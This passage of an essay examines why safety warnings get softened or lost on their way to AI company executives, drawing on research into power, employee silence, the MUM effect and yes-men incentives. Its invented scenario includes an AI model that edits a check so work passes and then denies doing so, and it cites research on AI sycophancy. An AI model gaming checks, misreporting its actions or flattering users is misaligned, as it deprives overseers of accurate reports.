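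If that result is sound, it is the most worrying one for AI safety, because a head of safety is the sort of expert whose advice a powerful person would take as a challenge. Tost and colleagues also report that when they led powerful participants to feel cooperative towards their advisers, those participants again gave experts' advice more weight than novices'.

Outsiders have less reason than usual to take these findings on trust. Harvard revoked Francesca Gino's tenure in May 2025 after accusations of data fraud, as Lee, Mao and Paulus reported in *Harvard Revokes Tenure From Francesca Gino*. She maintains her innocence and is suing the university, according to Poets & Quants (2025). The accusations concerned other papers. Many Co-Authors, a project that asked Gino's 143 co-authors where the data in their joint papers came from, publishes their answers without checking them. Both of her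 co-authors on the 2012 paper replied, and the project lists Gino as involved in collecting the data for all four experiments. Her involvement is not evidence that anything is wrong with them.

It is unclear why Tost and colleagues found a larger effect than See and colleagues. Tost and colleagues tested students in a laboratory and paid them for accuracy, while See and colleagues ran their coin-jar study online. But See and colleagues also found a small effect in their tuition study, which they ran in a laboratory with a prize for accuracy offered to about half the participants. Until independent researchers repeat the 2012 experiments, the smaller estimate is safer to apply to executives.

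Some people also listen less, whatever their position. Schultze et al. (2018) found that people high in agency, a trait that includes striving to assert oneself and gain achievement and power, took less advice. They made the data for all three studies public and preregistered one of them.

### Managers who doubt themselves

Insecure managers also shut out suggestions, so confidence can't be the whole explanation. In *Managing to Stay in the Dark*, Fast, Burris and Bartel (2014) report a field study in which managers who doubted they could meet the expectations of their role asked for input less often, and their staff offered less of it. In an experiment, participants who were led to doubt their ability as managers were harsher in judging an employee who spoke up and less willing to act on the idea. Defensiveness about their own competence explained the reaction.

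See and colleagues studied a different kind of confidence, which may explain why their finding looks like the opposite of this one. In the coin-jar experiment, people were sure of a particular guess and so saw little need for help. The managers in the later research doubted their fitness for the job, and suggestions from subordinates seemed to confirm that doubt. A leader who is sure of a judgment can hear a warning calmly and still give it too little weight, while one who feels unfit for the job is more likely to punish the person who brought it.

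A tester can bring another finding to an overconfident chief executive next month, with better evidence, but she may not try again with an executive who punished her the first time.

A chief executive can also be both kinds at once. After a run of good launches, he may be very sure of his feel for products but privately unsure whether he understands the deception tests at all. He would then listen politely to warnings about the product but do little about them, while he might react with hostility to warnings about deception because he feels insecure about that subject.

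### Would the same person listen in another post?

In an experiment by See and colleagues, some participants were randomly assigned to spend a few minutes remembering a time they had power. They then listened a little less than the others did. Because the groups did not differ in personality on average, this result is hard to explain by personality alone. However, it is a small effect from a brief exercise, and years of running a company might have a larger effect or, if people get used to power, a smaller one.

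Chatterjee and Hambrick found a similar pattern in acquisitions. Without press praise, highly narcissistic executives paid almost the same premium as other executives (29% against 28%), and narcissism by itself was not associated with more risk in either study. A board would have learned little about the risk of reckless decisions from the narcissism score of an executive whom the press didn't praise.

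Disposition still matters somewhat, since executives who changed companies kept their scores. But those scores measure an executive's public prominence, not how he or she takes bad news. A study could settle the question by following the same leaders from one post to the next and recording how they responded to warnings in each, but none of the researchers discussed here did that.

Several features of a leader's situation could make a difference at AI developers.

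Founder control may make it easier for a leader to ignore people. A hired chief executive who dismisses the head of safety may have to explain this to a board that can remove him, whereas a founder whom the board cannot easily replace has less to fear. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all co-founded the organisations they lead, though the head of Google DeepMind has a boss at Alphabet, its parent company. Founders don't appear to be more narcissistic than hired managers, at least on the index used by Chatterjee and Hambrick, who found that being a founder, chairing the board or owning a large stake did not predict a higher score.

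In another account of power that Tost and colleagues describe, one person has power over another to the extent that the other depends on him. On this view, an AI developer's chief executive becomes more powerful as investors and staff come to believe that the company could not manage without him, even if his title and formal authority stay the same. He has less power over a safety researcher whom rival companies would readily hire, so she may get a better hearing than her rank suggests.

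Formal position also seems to matter. *When Power Makes Others Speechless* (Tost, Gino and Larrick, 2013) reports that leaders who felt powerful talked more, and their teams communicated less and performed worse, but only when the leader held a formal leadership position. The same caution applies here because Many Co-Authors lists Gino as involved in all three studies.

AI executives differ most from the executives in the research in how famous they are. The average executive in Chatterjee and Hambrick's first study had a yearly press score of 0.87, less than half of what one wholly favourable article would earn. The heads of the best-known AI developers receive far more coverage, and much of it is hostile, which the researchers hardly ever saw. Their result is a reason to watch for the influence of praise on a celebrated executive, but it can't be extrapolated to one who appears on magazine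 covers and is also the subject of protests.

Hambrick told the American Management Association that the typical chief executive three decades earlier had been a "Steady Eddie", and that contemporary ones were much more likely to see themselves as something like celebrities. Thirty years is too short for human nature to change, so if he is right, boards must have started choosing different people, or journalists and investors must have started treating chief executives differently.

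PsyPost covered *Setting the tone to get their way*, a study by Christopher Tuggle and three colleagues on how narcissistic chief executives influence their boards to take more risk. According to the Strategic Management Society's account, these executives are adept at controlling what directors pay attention to. That would be easy at a developer whose board learns about safety warnings from the people who made the decision.

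### Judging a named executive from press accounts

The research does not support concluding from profiles and leaked messages that any particular person is or is not a narcissist, though readers often conclude that a particular AI executive is one.

Even the published index would be of little use. It gives the lowest photograph score to any company that issues no annual report, however vain its chief executive. A founder who draws a token salary and holds a large stake might look modest on pay. Counting how often somebody says "I" is the easiest method for amateurs to copy, but Chatterjee and Hambrick dropped it in 2011 because interviews had become so scripted that the counts no longer matched their other measures.

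Even if these problems were fixed and the analysts' ratings were perfectly accurate, the index could still give a high score to an executive of below-average narcissism. With a correlation of 0.82, an executive who scored one standard deviation above average on the index would have an expected narcissism rating 0.82 standard deviations above average, with a 95% range from about 0.3 below average to 1.9 above. Predicting from narcissism whether an executive will ignore a safety warning is far less certain than predicting the rating from the index.

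Press accounts are a worse source than the index. Chatterjee and Hambrick note that journalists have strong incentives to attribute a company's results to its leader's character. Reporters' sources have their own motives, and some may be resentful flatterers. A company's communications staff also decide much of what outsiders see. An arrogant remark in an interview might come from personality, a bad day, or advice to sound decisive for investors.

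A sound judgement would need different data, most of it requiring the executive's consent. One part would be a validated questionnaire and confidential ratings from several colleagues, as in See and colleagues' survey. The other would be a record of how the executive's estimates change after reading safety reports. For example, before reading a report, the chief executive might write down a 5% chance that testers will find the same deception in the next version of the model. The head of safety says 25%, and after reading the report the executive settles on 9%. The weight on advice is (9 − 5) / (25 − 5), or 0.2.

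An executive who moves only 0.2 of the way from their own estimate towards a worrying report may have good reasons to doubt it, so one such decision doesn't prove that they discount warnings. Over thirty decisions, though, a board could compare the weight the executive gave to worrying reports with the weight given to reassuring ones. If the averages were 0.2 and 0.7, and the worrying reports had turned out to be right at least as often, the board would have evidence that the executive discounts warnings. To tell whether this comes from the executive's personality or from the post, the board would need the same record from an earlier job, or from a period when somebody else had the final say.

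## Why employees withhold or soften bad news

A board can measure how much weight an executive gives to the warnings he receives, but that measurement leaves out the warnings staff withhold. People hesitate to pass on bad news even to strangers who have no power over them. Staff at an AI developer would therefore withhold some warnings under any chief executive, which makes it hard to tell how many they withhold because of a particular one.

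### A phone message for Glen Lester

In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser published an experiment that they had disguised as a study of deodorants. While participants compared the products, they overheard that a man called Glen Lester should call home immediately for either very good or very bad news, depending on their group. Then Lester walked in. According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, nine people in the good-news group gave him the full message at once, compared with two in the bad-news group.

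In an experiment by Rosen and Tesser, participants overheard either good or bad news meant for a man named Lester. Those who overheard bad news were more likely to tell him only that he should call home, without saying what kind of news it was. After about a minute, Lester said he was anxious about the call. *Stay away from bad news!* (2014), a Propaganda for Change article by a psychology student at the University of Warwick, reports that all but one participant eventually told him to call, but some still left out that the news was bad. Both groups felt equally responsible for delivering the message and were confident that they had understood it, so confusion does not explain the difference. Rosen and Tesser named this reluctance the MUM effect, for "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages".

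The participants who left out the bad part told Lester nothing false. The invented memo that reduced a lying model to minor honesty issues also softens the news by omission. The counts in the 1970 experiment are small, but other researchers have found the effect many times. *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News* (Dibble, 2008) cites a study in which workers at an agency for disabled people took longer to tell applicants about a refusal than about a grant.

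Psychologists disagree about why people withhold or soften bad news. They may dread the recipient's distress, or they may want to avoid looking callous. Charles Bond and Evan Anderson tested this by having participants give test results to somebody who was secretly working with the researchers. Participants who believed this person could see them through a two-way mirror delivered bad results more slowly than good ones. Those who believed they were out of sight delivered both at the same speed, which suggests that participants hesitated for the sake of appearances.

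The wish to manage other people's impressions doesn't fully explain why people withhold bad news. For *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown*, researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. When the message was important, finders sent on fewer of the cards that carried bad news, except in Madrid. The finders were strangers to the recipients, so they had no impression to manage.

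Dibble (2017), in *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, also found evidence that people withhold bad news out of concern for the recipient. He asked 360 students to imagine that they had glimpsed a close friend's exam score, which decided whether the friend would graduate on time, and that the friend then asked about it. On a seven-point scale, reluctance to share the score averaged 5.44 if the friend had failed and 2.27 if the friend had passed. Fear of distressing the friend predicted reluctance far better than fear of blame did (standardised coefficients of 0.79 and 0.12), and fear of looking bad did not predict it. These are students' guesses about how they would treat a friend. A tester is unlikely to care as much about the feelings of a chief executive she has met twice, although a head of safety who has worked with him for years might.

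In one experiment from Dibble's earlier dissertation, 114 participants passed on high, medium or low test scores, and the delay grew steadily as the score fell. People seem to hurry good news as well as delay bad news, so a record benchmark result may reach the chief executive days before a poor deception-test result from the same week. In another of the dissertation's experiments, participants who had to report a score cast doubt on the test only when the score was low.

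The invented team lead who asked a colleague to repeat the deception test was being careful. But if he repeats only the tests with alarming results and reports clean results after a single run, his caution will bias his reports, even if he has no wish to please anyone. Suppose a test catches a real problem 80% of the time, and he reports only problems that appear twice. If the two runs are independent, he will report only 64% of real problems (0.8 × 0.8).

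### Disliking the messenger

People who deliver bad news have some reason to worry that they will be disliked for it. John, Blunden and Liu (2019) ran eleven experiments, published in *Shooting the Messenger*, on how people feel about someone who delivers bad news but did not cause it. Warren (2019) describes several of them in *“Shooting the messenger” is a psychological reality*. In the first, a research assistant drew a number from a hat to decide whether a participant won $2, and a colleague read the result aloud. Losers rated the colleague as less likeable than winners did. In another, participants imagined getting biopsy results at a hospital with two nurses present. When the news was bad, they gave lower ratings to the nurse who delivered it, but not to the one who was there to book the next appointment.

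People also invented motives for the messenger. Participants could win 50 cents by guessing whether the next day's main Wall Street Journal headline would have an odd or even number of words. Those who guessed wrong thought the researcher who told them so had hoped they would lose. The dislike was stronger when the bad news was unexpected, and weaker when people knew the messenger meant well. In one study, participants also thought the messenger was less competent.

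None of these experiments involved a boss, and being liked slightly less by someone who has lost $2 is a trivial penalty. The penalty may be larger inside an AI company, where a deception finding three weeks before a launch is unexpected bad news and some executives already suspect safety staff of wanting to slow the company down. A flattering team lead already has an advantage over a blunt tester when the two disagree, and delivering the bad news may put the tester further behind.

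### What rank adds

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) review earlier research in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* and conclude that the MUM effect, the reluctance to pass on bad news, appears to be stronger between subordinates and their bosses. They trace the idea to the psychologist Leon Festinger, who wrote in 1950 that arranging a group into ranks automatically discourages criticism from below. They also cite studies, including Read (1962), as evidence that employees filter what they report most heavily when they want promotion and distrust their supervisor. Employees who want promotion have something to lose by reporting bad news, and distrust makes that loss seem more likely. Milliken and colleagues add that the evidence for this pattern is inconsistent, so it does not justify assuming that the most ambitious staff at an AI developer are the least truthful.

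*A Self-Presentational Approach to Transmission of Good and Bad News* reports an experiment with 275 students that connects reluctance to share bad news with ingratiation. Researchers varied whether the news was good or bad and how much the student depended on the person who would hear it. Students were more likely to pass on good news than bad, and the type of news interacted significantly with dependence. To test whether wanting to win favour explained the pattern, the researchers used students' ratings of how much likeability and gratitude they expected to gain. The students were responding to an imagined scenario, and a real employee depends on a boss for far more than they did on the listener.

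In a 1986 study, Janet Fulk and Sirish Mani surveyed more than 300 employees across eight ranks of a large public utility. They asked about four kinds of distortion: passing on only some messages, summarising with a changed emphasis, withholding useful information, and altering information. Employees who trusted their supervisor and found him or her supportive distorted less, and were especially less likely to pass on only some messages. Those who were unsure what their role required distorted more.

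This last result suggests a cause that has little to do with a leader's vanity. A tester assigned to look for hacking ability may notice that the model lies about its own actions. If nobody has decided whose job it is to report deception, she may assume that another team is already handling it.

### Silence across a whole company

Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken, both at New York University, wanted to explain why most people in an organisation would keep quiet about the same problem. They call this organisational silence. *Sounds of Silence* summarises the theory they published in 2000, beginning with a chief executive who wears no clothes. The employees can all see this but say nothing, and some compliment the outfit.

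"Organizational Silence" (Morrison and Milliken, 2000) traces employees' silence about problems to two causes at the top. One is managers' fear of negative feedback, especially from subordinates, whose criticism managers tend to consider less accurate and less legitimate than criticism from above. The other is a set of beliefs that managers seldom state, such as that employees are mainly out for themselves, that management knows best, and that agreement is a sign of a healthy organization. A manager who thinks this way will ask for feedback from people likely to agree and will take an objection as self-interest. At an AI developer, such a manager might assume that a tester who asks to delay a release wants more influence.

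Employees often rely on gossip to work out together whether it is safe to speak up. For example, somebody might disagree in a meeting and later miss a promotion for an unrelated reason. Colleagues connect the two events, and soon many people believe the company punishes dissent. Morrison and Milliken think employees often exaggerate the risk of speaking up in this way. Top managers may take employees' silence as consensus and feel more confident in their plans.

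Morrison and Milliken expect silence to be more likely where the top team has stayed together for years, the hierarchy has many levels and a few people make the decisions. Some AI developers fit the first and third conditions. But shared beliefs also form more easily where the staff is stable, and the staff of a company that doubles in size in a year is less stable. Morrison and Milliken assembled this theory from other research and did not test it as a whole. Their supporting figures include an Industry Week survey of 845 line managers, in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought that their organisation encouraged employees to express opinions openly.

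### Fear and futility

For a 2003 study, Milliken and colleagues interviewed 40 full-time employees who were taking part-time MBA classes. Thirty-four had at least once felt unable to raise an issue with their bosses that they thought was important. Only about half generally felt comfortable speaking up at their current organisation. The subjects employees kept quiet about included colleagues' or bosses' poor performance (37.5%), flaws in how the organisation worked (35%) and ethical or fairness issues (20%). A man at a non-profit organisation said: "When there are holes in the research process, we generally don't say anything".

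Interviewees could give several reasons for their silence, and Milliken and colleagues sorted them into categories. These were the consequences they expected:

| What they expected if they spoke up | Share of the 40 interviewees |
|---|---|
| Others would see them as a troublemaker, tattletale or complainer | 30% |
| It would damage a relationship they relied on | 27.5% |
| It would make no difference | 25% |
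| They would lose their job, a promotion or other prospects | 22.5% |
| It would upset or harm somebody else | 20% |

Ten interviewees cited futility (the belief that speaking up changes nothing) and nine cited fear of retaliation, a difference of only one person in a small sample. Many of the fears were social. Interviewees explained that someone labeled a "troublemaker" loses colleagues' trust and then their cooperation, and cannot do the job well without it. This can happen without a manager punishing anyone.

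In larger surveys, employees cite futility more often than fear as a reason for staying silent. Detert, Burris and Harrison analysed the answers of 439 full-time employees in the Cornell National Social Survey. Lean Blog's *Is Fear the Only Reason Employees Don't Speak Up at Work?* (2015) reports that 26% had withheld information because sharing it seemed futile and 20% because they feared personal consequences. It also quotes the researchers' finding that, in one large multinational corporation, futility was 1.8 times as common as fear as a reason for withholding ideas from a direct supervisor. Women were no more likely than men to hold back for either reason, and education and income made no significant difference.

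Whether fear or futility ranks first depends partly on how the reasons for silence are categorized. If being disliked counts as a personal consequence, the interviews point to fear more than futility. The Cornell survey also covered ordinary problems and improvements, and employees may weigh these reasons differently when the problem is a model that could help someone make a weapon.

Milliken and colleagues compare the decision to speak up to an expected-utility calculation, which one can write like this:

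speak up if p × B > q × C + e

An employee reports bad news when pB > qC + e. Here p is the chance that speaking up changes the decision, B is how much the employee values that change, q is the chance of suffering for speaking up, C is how bad that would be, and e is the effort. Suppose a tester values a delayed launch at 100 and rates the effort of writing an eleven-page report at 5. If she thinks the chance of changing the decision is 20%, the left side is 20. If she also sees a 10% chance of a setback that she rates at 200, the right side is 25, and she stays quiet out of fear. A credible promise of protection brings q to zero, which lowers the right side to 5, and then she writes the report.

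Now suppose that she has watched the chief executive ignore three earlier warnings and puts the chance of changing his mind at 2%. The left side is then 2, which is less than the 5 for effort alone, so she keeps quiet even though she is protected from retaliation. Milliken and colleagues warn that this kind of calculation leaves out emotion, since frightened people remember frightening examples and overestimate the danger.

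Employees tend to see warnings as futile under an overconfident executive who discounts them, and to be afraid of giving them under an insecure one who punishes the messenger. If an executive keeps discounting warnings, employees could therefore stop giving them. The survey of 451 chief executives gives this idea only limited support, because bad news kept reaching those who were flattered. But it came mostly from directors and managers at other companies, who risked little by mentioning a competitor's new product.

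An executive may not notice that employees are withholding information. In the Cornell survey, 42% of respondents said they sometimes spoke up but also withheld information when they had nothing to gain. A chief executive who hears an objection every week could reasonably believe his staff tell him everything.

### Rules that nobody announced

Some of this silence may have little to do with the present boss. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, used interviews at a large corporation and then surveys to study beliefs about speaking up that employees take for granted. From the pages' *Implicit voice theories* (2012), a reader's notes on the paper, lists five of them:

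- The boss will take criticism of a process personally, because he or she identifies with it.
- One needs solid data or a solution before speaking.
- One should not go over the boss's head.
- One should not embarrass the boss.
- Speaking up harms one's career.

Employees who held these beliefs more strongly were more often silent. Kelman (2012), in *Innovation*, reports that the researchers checked whether these employees simply had worse bosses by asking whether the boss got upset when people pointed out problems, or treated suggestions as disloyalty. When the analysis included both factors, silence was strongly related to the employees' beliefs and not at all to the boss's behaviour. When the researchers asked people whether they had ever experienced what they feared, they seldom said yes.

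This finding is the hardest in the literature to reconcile with the claim about flattery. It suggests that a tester who learned at school or in a previous job not to contradict her superiors will also keep quiet under a modest chief executive. If so, replacing a vain leader would bring out few of the warnings that employees withhold.

The analysis may understate the boss's part, however. If a boss's reactions shape what staff believe, and those beliefs keep staff silent, then the boss's behaviour will appear to have little effect in an analysis that includes both, because the beliefs will account for most of it. The analysis also relies on employees' descriptions of their own boss, and those who have never brought the boss bad news have not seen how he or she takes it.

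Some fears are also well founded. In a study described by Cambridge Judge Business School, researchers surveyed 138 pairs of co-workers in Belgium. Employees whose co-workers saw them as more constructively resistant to their supervisor reported more abuse from that supervisor, such as ridicule or the silent treatment. This doesn't show which came first, since people may resist a supervisor because he is abusive.

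Detert and Edmondson also found that employees who are unwilling to speak up sometimes don't feel afraid. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes their description of the feeling as "a sense of inappropriateness". A junior tester in a launch meeting may stay quiet because objecting seems out of place. If so, a leader who tells staff not to be afraid is addressing a worry that some of them don't have.

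### Why the better hospital units reported more errors

Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that members can speak up without being punished or humiliated. The New York Times' *Why Is It So Hard to Speak Up at Work?* traces the idea to the psychologist William Kahn in 1990 and credits Amy Edmondson, of Harvard Business School, with popularising it. Edmondson told SHRM, the human resources association, that employees hold back far more often than they speak freely.

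Edmondson's best-known finding is that better-led hospital units reported more mistakes, though one would expect them to make fewer. The usual explanation, given by the blog Counterplay, is that teams with more psychological safety talked about their mistakes while the others made the same mistakes and kept quiet. That the mistakes were the same is an interpretation, because concealed errors are difficult to count. But the alternative, that good leadership makes staff more careless, is hard to believe.

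The number of safety problems reported depends on how many problems employees notice and what share of them they report. Suppose an AI developer's staff notice 100 safety problems in one year and report 60, then notice 200 the next year and report 40. Reports fall by a third while the problems they notice double. If the chief executive praises managers for the apparent improvement, the managers have a reason to want the next figure to be even lower.

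The number of reports can also fall because the models are improving, or rise because they are getting worse. To tell whether this is happening, the company needs a second, separate count of problems. Suppose outside testers find 20 problems that staff could also have noticed, and staff had already reported 5 of them. That suggests staff report about a quarter of the problems they could notice, so 40 reports would imply roughly 160. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way, by marking some fish and counting how many turn up in the next catch. The method assumes that outsiders and staff find problems independently. If both mostly find the obvious ones, the true number is higher than 160.

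### How far to trust what people say about their silence

Most of the workplace evidence comes from people describing their own silence, because outsiders can't observe a report that nobody made. Milliken and colleagues recruited volunteers for a study they described as being about speaking to superiors, so people with a grievance may have been more likely to join. People's accounts of their own motives are even less reliable. Bond and Anderson suspected that people who had withheld bad news claimed to be sparing somebody's feelings because this sounds kind. Saying that speaking up would have been futile also flatters the employee, since it blames the boss for not listening, whereas admitting fear reflects badly on the employee.

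Experiments avoid some of these problems by measuring what people do, such as whether participants told Glen Lester the news was bad, rather than what they say about it afterwards. IEDP's *Why Don’t Employees Speak-Up?* describes a project that combined a laboratory experiment with a survey of healthcare workers and another across many industries, and identified employees' sense of having little power as a key factor in silence. When different methods agree, it is hard to doubt that employees stay silent, but the exact percentages and the ranking of motives remain uncertain. They would be at least as uncertain for AI developers, where a handful of surveys have asked staff about raising concerns.

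### When keeping quiet is reasonable

A concern may also be weak, and dropping it does not necessarily fail anyone. Brykman and Raver (2021) argue in *Why employees hesitate to speak up at work* that employees and employers both benefit when people research their ideas before raising them. The second of the five rules, on solid data, is close to what a good scientist would tell a student.

Executives can also get more warnings than they can handle. Suppose tests of a new model turn up 1,000 oddities, of which 10 are real dangers. If testers report 90% of the real dangers and 10% of the harmless oddities, the safety team gets 108 reports, and only 9 matter. With eleven false alarms for every real danger, the team will start to skim. If testers are stricter and report 60% of the real dangers and 1% of the harmless oddities, the team gets about 16 reports, of which 6 matter. It can read them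 all carefully, but it will never hear about the other 4 dangers.

The company should decide how much evidence a tester needs before reporting a concern, because the right standard depends on how much harm a missed danger would do. A tester who quietly applies her own standard makes that decision for the company. Requiring solid data before an employee speaks up also makes it harder to give warnings than suggestions. An employee with an idea for cheaper packaging can take a month to work out the figures, but a tester may have only three weeks before the release. If she must also propose a solution, she may not have one, since nobody yet knows how to reliably stop a model from deceiving its testers.

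Weak concerns can also add up. Suppose three testers on separate teams each see the model misreport its own actions in 2 out of 50 runs. Each sensibly decides that 2 runs could be a fluke and doesn't report them. The head of safety would probably have wanted to know that the same behavior appeared in all three tests, but none of the testers knew about the others' results.

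## Why employees paid on the boss's opinion echo it

A tester who doesn't fear her chief executive or feel awkward about giving him bad news may still slant a warning towards his opinion, because her pay depends on how good he thinks her work is. Economists can explain this without assuming that he is vain. In their theory, the boss wants the truth and is willing to pay for it.

### A boss without an answer key

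Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) showed that workers have a reason to conform to a supervisor's opinion when the firm evaluates them subjectively. The Overcoming Bias blog post *Why Yes Men* sets out the argument. A boss needs to estimate some quantity. An employee can estimate it too, more accurately if she works harder, and the boss has a rougher estimate of his own. Nobody will ever learn the true answer, so he can only judge her report by comparing it with his own estimate, and he rewards her when the two are close.

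Paying employees more the closer their estimates are to the boss's is reasonable up to a point. If the boss and the employees are all aiming at the truth, a careful employee's estimate will usually be closer to the boss's than a careless one's. Suppose the boss's estimate has an error variance (average squared error) of 1. If a careful tester's variance is also 1, the average squared gap between their estimates will be 2. For a careless tester with a variance of 4, the gap will be 5, so the careless tester will earn less.

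When a firm pays an employee more the closer her report is to her boss's opinion, she can earn more by shifting the report towards what she guesses the boss thinks. Prendergast traces this incentive to conform to the firm's need to make people work. Paying the same for any report would remove the reason to shade it, but also the financial incentive to work on it.

### From 6 to 2

A tester's evidence puts a risk at 6, on a scale where 0 means negligible, and she believes the boss thinks it is 0. Her evidence and the boss's view each estimate the true risk with an error variance of 1, and her estimate of the boss's view also has an error variance of 1. The three errors are independent and normally distributed, and the prior is flat, meaning that before the test nobody had reason to expect one level of risk over another. Under these conditions, the best way to combine two estimates is to weight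 each by its precision (one divided by its variance).

She first works out what she believes. Her evidence gets a weight of 1. Her reading of the boss is two errors away from the truth, his and hers, so its variance is 2 and its weight is ½:

best estimate of the risk = (1 × 6 + ½ × 0) / (1 + ½) = 4

Moving from 6 to 4 is honest because, at least under these assumptions, the boss's view contains some information that she would be wrong to ignore.

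She then works out which report will come closest to the boss's view. Her reading of him is now only one error from the target, so it gets a weight of 1. Her test evidence is two errors away, her own and the boss's, and gets ½:

report closest to the boss = (½ × 6 + 1 × 0) / (½ + 1) = 2

The weight on her own evidence has fallen from two thirds to one third. She believes the value is 4 but reports 2, although nobody has threatened her or asked for good news.

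If the boss does think 0 and she had given him her evidence of 6, he would have averaged the two and settled on 3. With a report of 2, he should settle on 1. Even if he knows her formula, he can't undo the shading exactly because he doesn't know what she guessed about his opinion. Her raw evidence would have cut his error variance by half, while the shaded report cuts it by a sixth.

Once testers can read the boss this well, the pay rule also gives them almost nothing extra for careful testing. The careful tester's average squared gap is 0.67 and the careless one's is 0.83, so the difference between them has fallen from 3 to about 0.17. Reading the boss better still raises a tester's pay.

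How much she shades depends on how well she knows his mind. In each row below, her evidence still says 6 and her best guess at his view is 0:

| What the tester knows about the boss's view | Her report | How much the report cuts the boss's error variance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 50% |
| A vague idea (error variance 4) | 4 | 33% |
| A fair idea (error variance 1) | 2 | 17% |
| He has announced it | 0 | 0% |

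An outsider who sees a chief executive surrounded by agreement therefore can't conclude that he is vain, because a modest successor who judged people the same way would get much the same reports. Vanity could still make things worse, for instance if a leader who enjoys hearing himself talk makes his views very clear to his staff.

### Students who changed their opinions

*Ingratiation and Favoritism* (Robin, Rusinowska and Villeval, 2012) reports a laboratory experiment in Lyon with 500 students, in groups of one manager and three workers. Everyone first gave opinions on four topics in artistic taste and public policy, including a carbon tax. The workers took a trivia quiz, and the manager chose which of the three would get the high payment. In one version, workers learned the manager's opinion and could revise their own before the manager saw it.

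Workers who initially disagreed with the manager moved towards the manager's answer in 57% of cases, compared with 32% when chance decided the payments, so some people conform for its own sake and others for money. Workers with low scores tended to move further. Managers rewarded agreement, but less when they knew that workers could have changed their answers to please them.

These managers seem to have favoured people who thought as they did. They weren't using agreement to check the quality of anyone's work, as the boss in Prendergast's model does, because a view on painting has no bearing on a quiz score. Robin and colleagues then made the quiz a more reliable measure of ability, and in another variation tied the managers' own pay to the workers' scores. Both changes made managers give more weight to performance, but neither stopped them from rewarding agreement. The stakes were small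 (about €15 for the session) and the experiment didn't involve hiding a danger, but the result suggests that better measures of safety work would weaken the incentive to echo the boss without removing it.

### Four handovers

In the invented company, the warning about deception goes from the tester to her team lead, then to the head of safety, the advisory group and the chief executive. If each person treated the incoming figure as their own evidence and applied the tester's weights, the lead would hear 2, the head of safety 0.67, the advisory group 0.22 and the chief executive 0.07. This calculation is crude, because a head of safety has other information and the errors would differ in size. But a serious finding could almost disappear even if each person made only the usual allowance for the next one's opinion.

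Other warnings stop altogether. If a warning has an 80% chance of getting through each of the four handovers, it has a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of arriving, though any single manager in the chain would seem fairly reliable.

On paper, a second route helps a lot. Suppose the tester can also tell an internal auditor, who reports to the chief executive. That route has two handovers, so the warning gets through 64% of the time. Both routes fail 0.59 × 0.36 = 21% of the time, so the warning arrives in about 79% of cases, even though each person is no more likely to pass it on.

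That calculation is valid only if the two routes fail for unrelated reasons, and fear is likely to affect both. Suppose half of all warnings are about routine subjects, and everybody always passes these on. The other half are about the chief executive's favourite project, and each person passes these on with a probability of 0.6. The average probability is still 0.8, but a warning about the favourite project gets through the main route 13% of the time, the auditor's route 36% of the time, and at least one of them only 44% of the time. If the company tested its reporting routes with routine warnings, every warning would get through and the test would miss the problem.

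The routes could share other weaknesses. In *Groupthink*, Bénabou models people who would rather not believe bad news about their prospects, and finds that denial is contagious when it harms others. An auditor who owns shares in the company, for example, might be as reluctant as the head of safety to believe that the next AI model is dangerous.

### Why reports grow vague

So far, the tester and the boss have differed only about the facts, but they may also want different decisions. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) studies a sender who knows something and a receiver who acts on what the sender chooses to say. In their model, the sender in effect reports only the range in which the true value lies, and messages can be more informative when the two want more similar things.

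In the textbook version of their theory, a risk is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100, and the chief executive acts on the level he expects after hearing from the team lead. The lead, who would like to launch, wants him to act as though the risk were 10 points lower than it is. If the chief executive believed exact figures, the lead would always subtract 10. The chief executive would learn to add 10 back, the lead would subtract more, and soon the chief executive could learn nothing from an exact figure.

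The lead can still credibly report a rough category, but only whether the risk is below or above 70. The chief executive acts as if the risk were 35 when he hears "below" and 85 when he hears "above". A lead who knows that the risk is exactly 70 wants him to act as if it were 60, which is equally far from 35 and 85, so the lead has no reason to prefer either message. If the gap between what the two want is 1 point, the lead can credibly distinguish up to seven categories. A gap of 5 points allows up to three, and a gap of 25 points or more allows only one, which gives the chief executive no information.

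*Dysmemic Pressure* (McEntire, 2025) describes a manager who needs a positive status report and an engineer who learns that vague optimism satisfies the manager, until "We're on track" means nothing. Economists call this extreme "babbling." The phrase "minor honesty issues" in a memo may be losing its meaning in the same way.

With a 5-point gap, the categories run from 0 to 53, from 53 to 87, and from 87 to 100. The alarming category is the narrowest because a lead who wants to launch gains nothing by exaggerating the danger. An alarming report from such a lead is therefore fairly precise, and by the same logic, so is a reassuring report from a safety team known for caution.

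### Where safety work has an answer key

Prendergast's theory applies only where nobody can verify the answer, and people can verify a good deal of AI safety work. The 60 runs in which the invented AI model edited the check, and the 45 in which it denied doing so, are in the logs, and another tester can run the job again. A tester who shaded those counts would gain little, and a colleague could easily catch her. The same is true of most automated evaluations with a fixed scoring rule.

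Somebody then has to judge how often the AI model would do this in ordinary use, which risk tier it belongs in, whether monitoring would catch it, and whether all this justifies a delay. Some of these judgements can't be checked until long after the next pay review, and others may never be, since a company that adds safeguards and has no accident can't tell whether it needed them. An echo of the chief executive's opinion is therefore more likely on the last of the tester's eleven pages, where she recommends holding the release, than in her transcripts.

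Similarly, research cited in Cheng and Reshidi's *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) found that AI assistants were more sycophantic on questions of opinion than on questions with an objective answer. In Cheng and Reshidi's own theory, nobody rewards the assistant for agreeing. Users check surprising answers more often, so an assistant can look more reliable by staying close to what the user already believes. An executive who sends only the alarming reports back for a second look gives his staff a similar reason not to alarm him. This is an analogy, because Cheng and Reshidi model a company that fixes its assistant's behaviour in advance, and testers don't fix theirs in advance.

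Checking everything at the same rate doesn't produce honesty in their theory either. An assistant that is less reliable than advertised then exaggerates, because bold answers make it seem well informed. People may do this too. Kim and Ryu argue in *Yes-Men and No-Men* that someone who alone knows how accurate his information is may defy an instruction in order to seem able.

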